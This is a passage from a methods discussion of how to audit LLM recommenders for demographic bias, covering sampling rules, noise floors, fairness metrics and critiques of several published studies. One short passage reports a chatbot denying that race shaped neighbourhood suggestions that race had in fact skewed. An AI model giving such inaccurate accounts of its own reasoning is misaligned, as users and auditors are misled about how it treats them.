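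The average of $I_u$ over all 150 users shows whether the model's response to the combined label differs from the sum of its responses to the separate labels. Differences in viewing history can't produce this result, because every label is paired with the same histories. The 900 lists for the combined labels come from only 150 people, so the auditor should calculate the uncertainty from 150 users, not 900 lists.

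Putting attributes into the prompt solves the small-group problem only for measuring how sensitive the model is to a label. It doesn't show how well the model serves real teenage girls. Their histories may contain films the model handles less well, and if so, they would get poor recommendations even from a neutral prompt. The auditor can't fill this gap by checking the crossed lists against later viewing. If the auditor labels an adult man's history "teenage girl", his later choices can show whether the list suits him, but not what a teenage girl would have wanted.

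Crossing can also give a misleading average if a label has different effects on different histories. In *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026) kept 4,995 MovieLens users with enough highly rated films, and 3,620 of them were men. An average over everyone in such a dataset would mostly measure how the label "female" changes recommendations based on men's histories. If the label changes recommendations for action fans but not for people who already watch romances, the average will overstate the effect on most women. The auditor can check this by repeating the calculation only for users whose true attributes match the label, but that brings back the problem of small groups. A sensible audit therefore uses the crossed design to measure how labels change recommendations, and uses real group members with their own histories to measure recommendation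 quality.

### The noise floor

Even in a crossed design, a changed list does not prove that the model reacted to the attribute. LLMs can give different answers to the same prompt, and small changes in wording can alter a list for reasons unrelated to sex or age. The *noise floor* is how much lists differ when no sensitive attribute has changed. An attribute's effect on list similarity can only be interpreted by comparing it with this noise floor.

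The simplest way to measure the noise floor is to send the same neutral prompt several times and compare the lists. This captures the randomness in how the model picks words. At a temperature of zero, though, the repeated lists may be identical, and the noise floor will look like zero when it isn't. So the auditor also needs neutral prompts that make the same request in different words.

Goksu and her or his colleagues' experiment shows why.

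They trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B, to recommend ten films from the MovieLens catalogue, and had it always choose the most probable next word. They then wrote five versions of the neutral prompt, including a paraphrase, a change of format and a compact version, and compared the list from one reference version with the lists from the other four. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.75, compared with 0.68 for a model trained on less varied wording.

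When Goksu and colleagues added a demographic descriptor, the lists changed less than they did when the prompt was paraphrased. The average similarity to the neutral list was 0.83 for gender and 0.82 for age. In a list of ten, a similarity of 0.75 means that roughly one and a half titles changed, while 0.83 means that about one did. An auditor who saw only the 0.83 might attribute the change to gender, even though a paraphrase would have changed the list at least as much.

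The comparison is inexact because the rewording figures come from a model trained on titles such as "The Matrix", while the descriptor figures come from one trained on the original MovieLens form, "Matrix, The". A full paraphrase also changes more of the prompt than a short descriptor does. A closer control would replace the descriptor with an irrelevant fact of the same length, such as the day of the week the user joined.

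Another of their results suggests that some of the change comes from adding any descriptor at all. The lists for the two age labels (under 35, and 35 or over) had a similarity of 0.84 to each other, slightly higher than their 0.82 similarity to the neutral lists. Both labels seem to have moved the lists partly in the same direction. The male and female lists had a similarity of 0.81 to each other, slightly lower than their 0.83 similarity to the neutral lists. Comparing labels with each other as well as with the neutral prompt helps separate the effect of a particular value from the effect of a longer prompt.

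A change smaller than the noise floor can still be a bias. For example, rewording the prompt might replace one random title in each user's list, while adding the word "female" might replace one action film with a romance in every woman's list. Both new lists would have the same Jaccard similarity to the original, but only the second change would shift a whole group's recommendations toward one genre. The auditor can test for this by comparing the genres of the added and removed titles.

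The noise floor can also differ between groups, which affects SNSR. Suppose the attribute prompt gives an average similarity of 0.48 for women and 0.60 for men, so SNSR is 0.12. If neutral rewording gives 0.55 for women and 0.66 for men, the attribute lowers similarity by a further 0.07 for women and 0.06 for men. The other 0.11 of the gap would exist because women's lists are less stable under any change of wording. A crossed design largely avoids this problem because it tests every label on the same histories, which have the same noise floor.

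Prompts in an audit can accidentally differ in more than the attribute being tested. Among the templates that Deldjoo and Di Noia print, the neutral one includes the user's film ratings and asks for films "the user will enjoy". The single-attribute template leaves out the ratings and asks for films that match the user's taste. The two-attribute template includes the ratings and calls the user "she". If the team sent prompts that match these templates, some of the measured change may come from these differences in wording.

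### Large changes after a single swap

Other models change their lists far more than Goksu and colleagues' model did. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, tested six open models on films, books and games. They paired each user's history with two values of one attribute, such as "The user is a woman" and "The user is a man", and kept every other word the same. They measured the change between the two lists of ten with rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to agreement near the top. With $A_d$ for the share of titles that the top $d$ places of both lists have in common, the printed formula is:

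$$\text{change} = 1 - (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{10} p^{d-1} A_d, \qquad p = 0.9$$

The formula as printed gives $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ for two identical lists. The team reports scores as low as 0.07, so it presumably rescaled the formula to make identical lists score 0.

Of the 54 combinations of model, dataset and attribute, 48 scored 0.40 or higher. These are the averages over the six models:

| | Gender | Age | Race |
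|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Books | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Games | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

Race caused the largest changes for films and books but the smallest for games, so an auditor can't assume the attribute that matters most in one domain will matter most in another. The models also differed widely, with scores for race and films ranging from 0.41 for Qwen-32B to 0.98 for Mistral-7B, whose two lists had almost nothing in common.

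The scores measure how much the lists changed, but not how much of the change was specific to gender, age or race. Lu and colleagues attribute all of it to the demographic words, the only part of the prompt that changed. But a model that is very sensitive to wording might also change its list after an irrelevant swap, such as "joined on a Monday" for "joined on a Tuesday", and separating the two effects would require a comparison of that kind.

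Their own check on age wording shows that phrasing affects the result. For Llama-8B on films, the change was 0.62 when the prompts described people "in their 20s" and "in their 50s", but 0.47 when they described a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old. The two pairs mean almost the same thing, yet the difference of 0.15 is large enough to alter a ranking of models or attributes. An audit should therefore use several phrasings for each label and report the range.

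Lu and colleagues also tried to remove the gender signal inside two models by editing their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. In Qwen3-32B, this reduced the internal difference between the "woman" and "man" prompts about eightfold. But the recommendation lists became more different, and the change score for films rose from 0.36 to 0.76. The team suggests that the edit destabilised how the model generates recommendations. If so, much of the 0.76 reflects instability rather than a stronger association between gender and taste.

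Unstable output causes similar problems when there is no user history. Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, gave models a catalogue of 500 items and asked them to rank the best 20 for a user described only by a sensitive attribute. On music, the average distance from the neutral list (one minus Jaccard similarity) was 0.46 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.27 for Gemma 3 4B. When the team read Llama's answers, they found that it often repeated items, sometimes listing the same song several times. They warn that this probably inflated its apparent bias, and they used Gemma for the remaining tests.

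Repeated songs inflate the measured difference between lists. If the neutral list has 20 different songs and the attribute list has only 16 because of repeats, their similarity can't exceed 16/20, or 0.80, even if all 16 songs appear in both. An auditor should therefore report, for each prompt, how many lists were incomplete, repeated items or contained titles outside the catalogue. Andre and colleagues averaged their results over five runs, which reduces random variation but doesn't remove the inflation. Comparing the neutral lists from different runs with one another would give a noise floor without requiring more runs.

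### Stated and implied attributes

Some words carry more than one attribute. In the cold-start tests, action films made up 35.0% of Gemma 3 4B's neutral recommendations. The share was 32.0% for "a male", 40.5% for "a boy", 18.0% for "a female" and 14.8% for "a girl". Andre and colleagues treat the differences within each pair, "male" and "boy" or "female" and "girl", as sensitivity to phrasing. But "boy" and "girl" also suggest youth, so the four prompts can be read as a small intersectional test. Suggesting youth raised the share of action films by 8.5 percentage points for males and lowered it by 3.2 points for females, an interaction contrast of −11.7 points. With five runs per label, this result is only suggestive, but it shows that an auditor who uses "girl" to test sex alone is also testing age.

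Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026), in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, studied less direct cues. They took neutral prompts that asked for jobs or news for "this user" and replaced those words with a pronoun ("her", "him" or "them") or a social role associated with an age group, such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen". They used nine values in all, but left high school students and retired people out of the job tests. They sampled 300 users from each of two datasets and paired every history with every value, which gave a crossed design that varied one attribute at a time. Three open models each returned five recommendations. The table gives SNSR for the ordinary prompt, based on Jaccard similarity.

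| | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, pronouns | 0.061 | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Jobs, social roles | 0.571 | 0.504 | 0.354 |
| News, pronouns | 0.223 | 0.138 | 0.035 |
| News, social roles | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

In the last row, the lists changed almost completely for every role, even though the SNSR suggests near-perfect fairness. SNSR misses changes that are equally large for every group, so an audit should always report the average similarity alongside it. Part of the problem is that the models wrote their own headlines, and Jaccard similarity counts a reworded headline as a new item. Rotar and colleagues added BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, but the SNSR for the same row was still only 0.010 to 0.063.

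The large gaps for jobs are also hard to interpret as age bias. "A college student" implies an age, but also that the person is studying and may want part-time or entry-level work. Recommending different jobs to a student and a working professional could be good advice. Pronouns are a cleaner test of gender because they add little other information.

None of these experiments shows whether stated or implied attributes have the larger effect, because they used different models, datasets and measures. To find out, an auditor could give one model the same user histories with "The user is a woman", the pronoun "her" or a typically female name added, and compare the recommendations for each version with those for its male equivalent.

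Rotar and colleagues also tested three instructions meant to make the models fairer. One told the model that it was an unbiased recommender, another asked it to reflect on possible biases, and the third named the attribute that should not bias it. In the best case, Llama's SNSV for social roles in job recommendations fell by 74%, from 0.208 to 0.054. The team concludes that the instructions generally helped, but the effect depends heavily on the attribute. For job recommendations, SNSR based on Jaccard similarity improved in eight of nine combinations of model and instruction for social roles, but got worse in seven of nine for pronouns. Gemma's gap for pronouns roughly tripled under all three instructions, from 0.061 to between 0.167 and 0.180.

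The instruction that named the attribute sometimes led the model to over-promote a group. When a news prompt said "her" and told the model not to be biased about gender, the headlines contained a disproportionate number of female words. The team read the answers and found more stories about women's achievements and women's sports, while the lists for "him" and "them" stayed largely the same. Naming gender may have increased the effect of a pronoun that would otherwise have made little difference. The instruction, though intended to protect women, could then worsen recommendations for a woman whose history is all about finance or football.

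## Choosing which part of the user's history the model sees

An auditor who compares prompts with different labels must also choose which part of the user's history to include. Deldjoo and Di Noia limited profiles to ten items because a full record often exceeded the token limit, the most text the model could process at once. In FairEvalLLM, Deldjoo adds that a long history may also add noise. Current models accept far longer prompts, so the token limit no longer requires stopping at ten items. Longer histories still cost more, since an audit repeats every prompt for every label and a commercial service pays for each word it sends.

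### Three sampling rules on one history

CFaiRLLM compares three rules for choosing items from the user's history. Random sampling picks from anywhere in the history, top-rated sampling takes the highest-rated items, and recent sampling takes the latest ones. Suppose Dana, the invented fan of *Alien*, *RoboCop* and *The Thing*, has rated eight films and the prompt has room for three.

| Order watched | Film | Rating | Top-rated | Recent | One random draw |
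|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Alien* | 5 | yes | | |
| 2 | *The Thing* | 5 | yes | | |
| 3 | *Ghostbusters* | 3 | | | yes |
| 4 | *RoboCop* | 5 | yes | | yes |
| 5 | *Notting Hill* | 2 | | | yes |
| 6 | *Amélie* | 4 | | yes | |
| 7 | *Titanic* | 3 | | yes | |
| 8 | *Clueless* | 4 | | yes | |

The top-rated profile describes a fan of science fiction and horror, while the recent profile describes someone who watches romances and comedies. If the auditor adds that Dana is a woman, a model that associates women with romance might replace several recommended films for the top-rated profile but almost none for the recent one, which already suggests a taste for romance. The same model would then look biased or fair depending on the rule used to select the profile. The random profile is one of 56 possible draws, and it includes a film that Dana disliked.

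Recent items can also misrepresent a person. An example prompt in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) lists films in the order a user watched them, including *American Beauty*, *Magnolia* and *Fight Club*. Its good recommendations for that user include *West Side Story*, *Dirty Dancing* and *Grease*, which few people would have guessed from those dramas.

Top-rated sampling needs a rule for ties. Dana has three films with the top rating, but a user who rates generously may have sixty for ten places. Lu and colleagues order items by rating and then by recency, with at most twenty per profile, so every prompt for a user contains the same items. Breaking ties at random reintroduces random sampling. Rules can also be mixed. Deldjoo lists some older songs as evidence of general taste and then the latest few in order, arguing that the recent songs are essential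 where timing matters.

### CFaiRLLM's results under each rule

The table gives Deldjoo and Di Noia's MovieLens results, based on Jaccard similarity.

| | Random | Top-rated | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity, men | 0.168 | 0.676 | 0.634 |
| Average similarity, women | 0.167 | 0.613 | 0.592 |
| SNSR, sex | 0.0010 | 0.0635 | 0.0424 |
| SNSR, age | 0.0426 | 0.0793 | 0.0639 |
| SNSR, sex and age | 0.1082 | 0.1288 | 0.1442 |

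In lists of ten, a similarity of 0.17 means that about three titles survived the addition of the label. Between 0.6 and 0.7, seven or eight did. Random sampling therefore went with by far the largest changes, yet it has the lowest SNSR in all three groupings, because the lists changed by similar amounts for everyone. (The combined figures exceed the single-attribute ones under every rule, but a range over six small groups tends to be wider anyway.)

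Deldjoo and Di Noia conclude in their summary that top-rated and recent sampling reduce bias compared with random sampling. This holds for similarity but not for the SNSR figures above, which are the ones meant to measure unfairness.

The order of the rules changes again with PRAG, the measure that takes ranking into account. For sex, SNSR based on PRAG is 0.0505 under random sampling, 0.0376 under top-rated and 0.0145 under recent, so random goes from best to worst. For the six combined groups, it is 0.2625 under random, 0.1036 under top-rated and 0.1208 under recent. Even with Jaccard similarity, the result depends on whether the auditor compares groups by difference or by ratio. The highest of the six group averages is 2.1 times the lowest under random sampling, but only about 1.3 times under the other two rules. An average similarity as low as 0.17 leaves little room for a large difference.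 Deldjoo and Di Noia acknowledge that no rule is best on every definition of fairness.

The rule also affects which group looks worst off. These are the similarities for the combined groups:

| | Random | Top-rated | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male teens | 0.205 | 0.473 | 0.550 |
| Young men | 0.153 | 0.591 | 0.600 |
| Adult men | 0.163 | 0.602 | 0.607 |
| Female teens | 0.179 | 0.536 | 0.462 |
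| Young women | 0.126 | 0.530 | 0.568 |
| Adult women | 0.097 | 0.474 | 0.474 |

Male teens are the most advantaged group under random sampling and the most disadvantaged under top-rated sampling. Female teens come last under recent sampling. An auditor who tried only one rule would have named one group as the most disadvantaged without seeing that the result depended on the rule. Adult women are last or nearly last under all three rules, which is better evidence of a real pattern. But fractions elsewhere in the results imply that the sample included only about eight adult women, so two or three unusual viewers could have produced it.

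Deldjoo and Di Noia also tested profiles of five, ten and fifteen films, chosen at random or from the user's top-rated films, in prompts that stated the user's sex. They report that similarity rose as the profile got longer and that how the films were chosen mattered more than how many there were. But SNSR was often lowest at ten films and slightly higher at five and fifteen, so their conclusion that longer profiles, especially top-rated ones, make recommendations fairer goes further than their results support. They published this test only as a heatmap for one attribute, so it is hard to tell how large the differences were.

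### Whether the random histories were the same in every prompt

Deldjoo and Di Noia suggest that the drop from about 0.65 to 0.17 occurs because randomly chosen items make a poor profile, so the model relies more on stereotypes. The drop could also come from how the films were sampled. If their program drew ten new films for each prompt, the neutral and attribute prompts contained different histories, and the lists would have differed even if the model had ignored the label.

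They do not say whether they reused the draw, and their paper does not link to code that would show this, so what follows is an inference from the published numbers.

Suppose a user has $H$ films available and the program draws $N$ of them, twice. The expected number of films in both draws is:

$$\frac{N^2}{H} = \frac{10 \times 10}{120} \approx 0.83$$

With about 120 films available, as in this dataset, two randomly drawn profiles of ten films would share less than one film on average, and 40% of the time they would share none. Top-rated and recent sampling pick the same films each time, provided that ties are broken consistently. Redrawing would therefore lower similarity only under random sampling, and would do so for every group, which matches the results.

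It would also shrink the gap between groups. Under top-rated sampling, the similarities correspond to roughly 8.1 shared titles for men and 7.6 for women. Suppose the label has the same effect under random sampling, but only 35% of those titles remain shared when the history is redrawn. The lists would then share about 2.8 titles for men and 2.7 for women, giving similarities of 0.16 and 0.15. SNSR would fall from 0.06 to 0.01 without any change in how the model responds to the label. The near-perfect SNSR of 0.0010 for sex could arise this way.

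Cold-start tests by Andre and colleagues, which gave the model no user history, suggest the same. Film recommendations made with and without a sensitive attribute had an average similarity of about 0.45, even though the model knew nothing else about the user. It would be odd if including ten real films made recommendations much less stable than including none. The comparison is rough because those tests used other models and gave them a fixed catalogue of 500 films, which makes overlap more likely.

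CFaiRLLM's single-attribute template leaves out the user's ratings, but this is unlikely to be the main cause of the low similarity under random sampling. Under top-rated sampling, the omission loses little information because nearly all the ratings are high. Under random sampling, it hides which films the user disliked, so a model given *Notting Hill* without its rating of 2 might recommend more romantic comedies. However, the two-attribute template includes the ratings, and its similarity under random sampling is no better, averaging 0.15 across the six groups.

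Redrawn histories seem the most likely explanation, but a poor profile could also have contributed. An auditor can separate the two by sending the neutral prompt twice, each time with a different random draw from the user's history. If the two resulting lists have a similarity of about 0.17, the new history accounts for the change. If the similarity is much higher, the label must be responsible for much of the change. Until someone runs this test, CFaiRLLM's random-sampling results shouldn't count as evidence that weak profiles lead to stereotyping.

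### Why one rule can affect groups differently

Fixing the draw removes this problem, but applying the same rule to everyone can still give some groups better profiles than others, partly because users' histories differ in length. Ten random films are 40% of the history of someone who has rated 25 films and 2.5% of the history of someone who has rated 400, so they are likely to represent the lighter user's taste more fully. Activity in MovieLens-1M is very uneven, with a Gini coefficient of 0.53 (0 would mean that every user had rated the same number of films). If men in the sample have rated more films than women, a gap between them may partly reflect this difference.

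If the auditor does redraw, history length matters even more. Two draws of ten films have an average of four in common for the user with 25 ratings, but only 0.25 for the user with 400. Heavy raters would look more sensitive to the label simply because their profiles changed more.

Rating habits matter mainly for top-rated sampling. If a user gives many films five stars, the tie-breaking rule determines which of them enter the profile. A strict user's profile may contain all of their favourites plus some films they only liked. In the music data, Deldjoo and Di Noia converted play counts into ratings, so "top-rated" means "most played". A teenager who has had one album on repeat for a month would get a much narrower profile than an adult who plays many artists a little.

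LLMs tend to favour mainstream or culturally dominant items over niche and local ones, as Ma and colleagues note in their survey. If a user's profile lists obscure films, the model may have little information about them and rely more on the label than it would with well-known films. The sampling rule could affect this too, for instance if a user's favourites are obscure but their recent viewing is whatever was popular that month.

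*Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025), a study by the music streaming company Deezer, provides some evidence that profiles work better for some people than for others. Three LLMs wrote summaries of users' musical taste. The researchers asked 64 participants whether they recognised themselves in the summaries, and separately tested how well the summaries worked for recommendation. Profile quality varied across users and items, and the results of the two tests were only weakly correlated. An auditor therefore can't judge a sampling rule just by asking whether the profile looks like the user. Because the study tested written summaries rather than lists of items, it supports the general concern that profile quality differs between users more than any claim about random or recent sampling.

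Groups can also become less comparable before auditors sample any items, because auditors usually exclude people with short histories. Goksu and colleagues required at least 22 films rated 4 or higher, which removed 1,045 of 6,040 MovieLens users. Rampisela and colleagues removed users and items with few interactions, and their film test set contained 620 people. Deldjoo chose 80 users with moderate activity from each dataset. These are reasonable choices for testing a recommender, since auditors can't score recommendations for a person with no later viewing.

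Such filters can change the result of a comparison between groups, though. Suppose that light users have an average score of 0.40 and heavy users 0.60, whatever their age, and that half of teenagers but only a tenth of adults are light users. The averages are 0.50 for teenagers and 0.58 for adults. After the auditor drops light users, both groups average 0.60. This result is correct for heavy users, but it leaves out the teenagers whom the recommender serves badly. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens in LLM audits. An auditor can at least report how many people each filter removed from each intersectional group, and repeat the analysis with a lower threshold.

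### No history, and one added preference

When the prompt contains no history, only the label distinguishes one user from another. In tests by Andre and colleagues, Western films made up 91.3% of Gemma 3 12B's list for a user with no stated attributes, 94.0% for "an American", 48.0% for "a Chinese" and 22.0% for "a Japanese". Gemma's recommendations for the unlabelled user were much like those for an American, so Americans would appear advantaged if fairness were measured by similarity to the unlabelled user's list.

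They then added that the user was an "action movie fan" to test whether a stated preference would reduce the influence of the labels. The distance from the neutral list fell for many attributes, with especially large drops for some that had started high, such as "girl". Andre and colleagues take this as strong evidence that relevant context reduces bias.

The evidence is weaker than that, since it comes from one preference, one model and one type of item, and appears only as a plot. Some of the extra overlap may also be mechanical. Two lists of twenty chosen at random from 500 films would share 0.8 titles on average. If the preference restricted both to, say, 100 action films, they would share four, even though the choices within the genre were still random. The same team had also found that Gemma's smaller 4B version recommended action films less often to girls and women, so a preference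 for action directly counters that stereotype. Describing the user as a "romance fan" might have less effect for a girl and more for a boy.

FairEvalLLM offers some evidence in the other direction. Deldjoo compared random profiles with profiles based on how often users had chosen an item, and added worked examples of good recommendations to some prompts. The gaps between age groups grew as he added examples, but only one of the twelve reported comparisons was statistically significant (p = 0.022). If there were no real differences, twelve independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 46% of the time. Neither study settles whether more information about a user makes an LLM recommender fairer. A detailed history probably weakens crude stereotypes, but an auditor should measure this for the model in question.

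### Balancing the histories used for training

A developer who trains an LLM on recommendation data also has to choose which users' histories to train on. If most of the training examples come from men, the model may learn men's viewing patterns better. An obvious remedy is to balance the examples, and researchers had already tried resampling to reduce gender gaps in conventional music recommenders.

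Goksu and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B. Their standard training set had 20 examples from each of 4,995 users, or 99,900 in total. Each example paired part of a user's history with films the user went on to like. The gender-balanced version had the same total but took half of the examples from each gender, so the 3,620 men contributed an average of 13.8 examples each and the 1,375 women 36.3. The age-balanced version took half from users under 35 and half from older users. The training prompts never stated gender or age.

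They measured quality by the hit rate, the share of users whose held-out film appeared among the ten recommendations. The neutral gap is the difference in hit rate between the two groups when the prompt states no attribute. To test sensitivity to labels, they kept each user's ten-item history the same in every prompt, so changes in the sampled history can't explain these results.

| | Standard, gender | Gender-balanced | Standard, age | Age-balanced |
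|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 12.47% | 11.32% | 12.47% | 12.39% |
| Neutral gap, percentage points | 0.45 | 1.21 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Similarity to neutral list | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.820 | 0.831 |
| SNSR | 0.052 | 0.064 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Similarity between the two labels' lists | 0.811 | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.847 |

Gender balancing made every figure worse. Age balancing left the hit rate almost unchanged and improved three of the other four figures, but the fourth, SNSR, rose from a very low level. Goksu and colleagues conclude that developers should test balancing separately for each attribute.

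The difference may arise because balancing the data by gender changed it much more than balancing it by age, where the groups were already closer in size. Women supplied 28% of the standard examples, so raising their share to half meant taking many more examples from the same 1,375 histories and discarding almost a third of the men's examples. The extra examples would often overlap and teach the model little that was new.

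However, the changes in the neutral gap are too small to support much of a conclusion. With these numbers of users and a hit rate of about 12%, the standard error of the gap is roughly one percentage point for either attribute. None of the four gaps is clearly different from zero, so the apparent widening for gender and narrowing for age could both be chance. The lower hit rate after gender balancing, about 57 fewer successful recommendations, is more noteworthy. But each version was trained only once, and training it again the same way might have given a somewhat different result.

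Adding facts about films did at least as well as balancing. When Goksu and colleagues added 7,683 questions and answers about genres and plots to the standard examples, the hit rate was 12.24%, and the neutral gap was 0.10 points for gender and 0.32 for age. The same uncertainty applies to these gaps. Still, a group may get poor recommendations because the model has too little information about the films its members watch, and more examples from the same few people won't necessarily fix that.

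### A sampling procedure for an audit

The auditor should draw each user's profile once, save it, and use the same items, order and ratings in the neutral prompt and every attribute prompt. The published audit should state the number of items, the rule for ties and whether every prompt used the same draw. A line or two on these details would have resolved the uncertainty about CFaiRLLM.

A saved random draw is only one of many possible profiles, so the auditor should repeat the full set of prompts with several random draws, and also with top-rated and recent items. Five random draws and the two other rules give each user seven profiles. With CFaiRLLM's four prompts per profile, that would make 28 requests per user, or 4,200 for 150 users. If the full history fits within the model's token limit, it is a useful eighth profile because it involves no selection.

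For random sampling, the auditor should average each user's similarity scores over the five draws before averaging within groups, so that the luck of a single draw doesn't inflate SNSR. The results for individual draws are still worth reporting because they show how much the scores vary with the sampled history. Comparing a user's neutral lists across draws also shows how much the recommendations change when only the history changes. This comparison requires no extra runs and complements the noise floor from rewording.

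If the audit concerns a particular service, the main result should use that service's sampling rule, since the rule determines what its users receive. For a general claim about a model, the auditor should report the full range of results. Suppose SNSR for sex and age ranges from 0.03 to 0.09 across the random draws and is 0.10 for top-rated items and 0.04 for recent ones. The auditor would then report a gap of 0.03 to 0.10 and the group that came last under each rule. If that group keeps changing, the audit has not identified a disadvantaged group.

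## Deciding what counts as worse treatment

An auditor may find that women's lists change more than men's, but that alone doesn't show that women got worse recommendations. A new list can suit a user better than the old one, and a list that never changes can be poor from the start.

### Three outcomes and their measures

The easiest outcome to observe is a change in the list when the prompt states an attribute. List similarity measures this and requires only the two lists. A more serious outcome is that the new list no longer matches the user's tastes. Preference match, the score that Deldjoo and Di Noia added in CFaiRLLM, is meant to detect this. An auditor can also use only the neutral prompt and check whether one group gets less accurate lists than another.

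Two common measures of accuracy are NDCG and the hit rate, the share of users whose list contains at least one correct title, meaning one from their held-out history. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also takes account of position. A correct title at rank $i$ earns $1/\log_2(i+1)$ points, which is 1 at the top, 0.63 in second place, 0.50 in third and 0.43 in fourth. The auditor adds up the points and divides by the highest total that a list of that length could have earned:

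$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i c_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\text{highest possible total}}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the title at rank $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that Dana, the invented science fiction fan, went on to watch and enjoy *The Matrix*, *Predator*, *Arrival* and *Gravity*. Her neutral list had *The Matrix* second and *Predator* fourth, which earns 1.06 points. A perfect list would have all four films at the top and earn 2.56, so the neutral list's NDCG is 0.41. The prompt that identified her as a woman produced a different and better list, with *Arrival*, *The Matrix* and *Gravity* in places two to four and an NDCG of 0.61. The hit rate doesn't show this improvement because both lists count as hits.

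Users with long held-out histories get more hits by luck, which can distort accuracy comparisons between groups. In CFaiRLLM's film data, the held-out histories average 27 films and together cover 1,590. Ten titles picked at random from those 1,590 would include at least one hit for 16% of users with 27 held-out films and 29% of users with 54. If the men in a sample have rated more films, even a random recommender will look more accurate for men. Holding out the same number of films for every user removes this advantage.

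### FaiRLLM's case for measuring change

FaiRLLM would count Dana's new list towards a low average similarity for women. If men's lists changed less, the audit would report that women were at a disadvantage.

Zhang and colleagues justify this by pointing to users who don't disclose their sex or race. If those users get much the same list as users who say they are men, the model is in effect treating them as men.

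Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, found a default of this kind. They sent about 120,000 synthetic requests to seven chatbots, asking for US colleges or for neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. They then looked up the share of people in each recommended place who were of the user's race. For White users, this share stayed close to the neutral level even when the prompt stated their race. For Black, Hispanic and Asian users it rose, and it rose most when they stated their race outright. White users therefore got much the same list whether or not they stated their race, while other users had to state theirs to get a different one.

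FaiRLLM's weak point is that it never checks the lists against users' tastes. It uses the list for declared women to estimate what women would get if the model knew their sex, but that list may reflect a stereotype. If a model recommends romances to every declared woman, a neutral list of thrillers will look biased against women, including those who prefer thrillers.

### CFaiRLLM's reply

Deldjoo and Di Noia object that a change in the list may be useful personalisation. Their clearest example is a user who has enjoyed comedies and action films from 1977 to 1998. When the prompt says she is female, most of the list changes but it remains as accurate as before, and they call this fair. When the prompt says she is a teenage girl, the list stays close to the neutral one but loses both of its correct titles. They consider this unfair, although a measure of list similarity would rate it as fairer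 than the first case.

This is a good objection, but it treats past behaviour as a record of taste. A held-out history of 27 films can't show that a user would love a film she has never come across. Earlier recommendations may also have shaped the history. If a service has always shown women romances, its records will contain many women who watched romances, and a stereotyped list will look accurate.

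Kantharuban and colleagues suggest another test: whether the user wanted their identity to affect the recommendations. A Black student who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" may well want to hear about historically Black colleges. A student who only mentions volunteering for an organisation that serves Black communities has not asked for that, but such mentions also shifted the recommendations, though by less. Dialect had a small effect that was only sometimes statistically significant.

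The chatbots' explanations of their own suggestions were also unreliable. The team asked GPT-4o whether race had influenced the neighbourhoods it suggested to Black users. When its answer was no, those neighbourhoods were 15.9% Black on average, compared with 12.5% when the prompt contained no hint of race. When its answer was yes, they were 35.6% Black.

Kantharuban and colleagues see a problem with either policy. If a model ignores identity, it gives the best service to people who resemble its default user. If it uses identity without being asked, it could steer people by race, which is a particular danger for housing in cities with a history of redlining, the practice of denying services and homes to minorities outside certain areas.

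Even when users state their race, a narrow list can be a sign of stereotyping. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's contained over half. An auditor can measure this share without knowing anyone's tastes. But the study can't show which suggestions users would have welcomed, because the users were synthetic. It also varied only race, and the team notes that Black women might see different results.

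For a chatbot, the right test seems to be what the user wanted. This test also supports CFaiRLLM's objection to counting every change as bias. CFaiRLLM's attribute prompts explicitly tell the model to take the user's sex or age into account, so a model that changes its list in response is following instructions.

### Preference match, step by step

Preference match is the Jaccard similarity of the neutral list $R$ and the attribute list $R^a$ once the auditor has removed every title outside the user's held-out history $T$:

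$$\text{preference match} = \frac{|R \cap R^a \cap T|}{|(R \cup R^a) \cap T|}$$

In Dana's case, the two lists contain four distinct correct films and share only *The Matrix*, so preference match is 1/4. That is lower than her list similarity of 0.43, although the new list is more accurate. Other cases show the same problem:

| Correct titles, neutral prompt | Correct titles, attribute prompt | Preference match | Effect on the user |
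|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, B | 1 | None |
| A, B | C, D | 0 | Equally accurate |
| A | A, B, C | 1/3 | Better |
| A, B, C | A | 1/3 | Worse |
| None | A, B, C | 0 | Much better |
| A, B, C | None | 0 | Much worse |
| None | None | 0/0 | Both lists fail |

The formula measures whether the model found the same correct titles both times, not whether the user gained or lost. Deldjoo and Di Noia use a different principle in their example, where they call the changed list fair because it is as accurate as the neutral one.

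They also give no rule for users whose two lists contain no correct titles. The printed formula then divides zero by zero, a kind of flaw that researchers often leave unexamined when they adopt fairness measures, according to *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*. The results suggest that these users score 0, because the average for adult women is exactly 0.0000 with random profiles and both attributes in the prompt. Correct titles are so rare in these lists that some of the women almost certainly had none, and a score of 1 for any of them would have raised the average.

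Judging from the published averages, the program may not have used the printed formula. With top-rated profiles, the average for about eight adult women is 0.0125, which makes a total of 0.1. With recent profiles, the average for about seven female teens is 0.0159, which makes a total of one ninth. To get a total of 0.1 from the printed formula, one woman would need ten distinct correct titles across her two lists, with only one appearing in both. More likely, the program divided by the length of the list, which was ten titles, or nine if one had no match in the catalogue. Two lists with no correct titles would then score 0/10 without a special rule.

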